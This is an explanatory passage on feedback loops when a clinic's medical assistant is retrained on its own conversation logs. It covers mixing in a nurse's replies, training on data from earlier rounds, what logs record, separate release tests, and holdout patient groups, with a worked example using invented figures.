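Data from the demonstrator can keep the loop from running away. Take the factor of 1.2, with which reply lengths grow without limit, and let half of each training set come from the nurse, whose replies average 3 sentences. If the trained length is the average over the whole set, then

next length = 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (2 + 1.2 × previous length) = 2.5 + 0.6 × previous length

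This settles at 6.25 sentences. In general, growth stops only if the share of new data multiplied by the factor is below 1. Even then, the result may not be good, since 6.25 sentences is still more than twice the nurse's average.

Keeping logs from earlier assistants can also help. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that training on data from several earlier rounds converges for more problems than training on only the latest data, and often faster. In the allergy example, an assistant trained on only the latest data alternates between asking every patient and asking none. If each round instead trains on equal amounts of data from all earlier rounds, the share of patients it asks is 100%, 0%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40% and 50% in successive rounds, and gradually settles near half.

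Patients in the nurse's old logs opened with six facts, so the logs are of limited use for teaching the assistant to reply to patients who treat it differently. The clinic should therefore have the nurse correct a random sample of new conversations in every round of retraining. Her corrections show the right reply to patients as they now behave, and a random sample includes patients who never complain.

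Each log should record which model wrote each reply, the date, the model's instructions, the tools it could use and the welcome message the patient saw. With these labels, the developer can exclude logs from a model later found to be faulty, give more weight to the nurse's replies, and measure how much successive models change. The log should also store the probability the model assigned to each token, since nobody can recover it after the model is gone.

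The clinic also should not decide on a release using the same signal it used for training. If patients' ratings are part of the reward, a second nurse's judgment of the advice, as in the clinic's first trial, is a better test.

The clinic can also hold out two random groups of patients. One group meets every new assistant, but its conversations never enter the training data. If the assistant does better with other returning patients than with this group, it may have learned those patients' habits without improving in general. Rodemann and colleagues didn't test this check, but their results are a reason to use it. The clinic also has to look at first-time patients separately to learn about people who haven't used the service.

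The other group keeps an older assistant for several rounds, which separates the effect of retraining from changes that would have happened anyway. With invented numbers, the average number of facts in opening messages might be:

| | Before retraining | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who keep the old assistant | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Patients who get each new assistant | 4.5 | 3.7 |

The drop was 0.8 facts in the group with the retrained assistant and 0.3 in the group that kept the old one, where perhaps the season brought simpler complaints. Retraining therefore accounts for about 0.5, but without the second group the clinic would attribute the whole 0.8 to it. Under the assumptions used earlier, about 250 patients per group are enough to detect a difference of 0.5. As in the earlier experiments, returning patients have to stay in the same group, and the clinic should end the comparison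 if the old assistant proves less safe.
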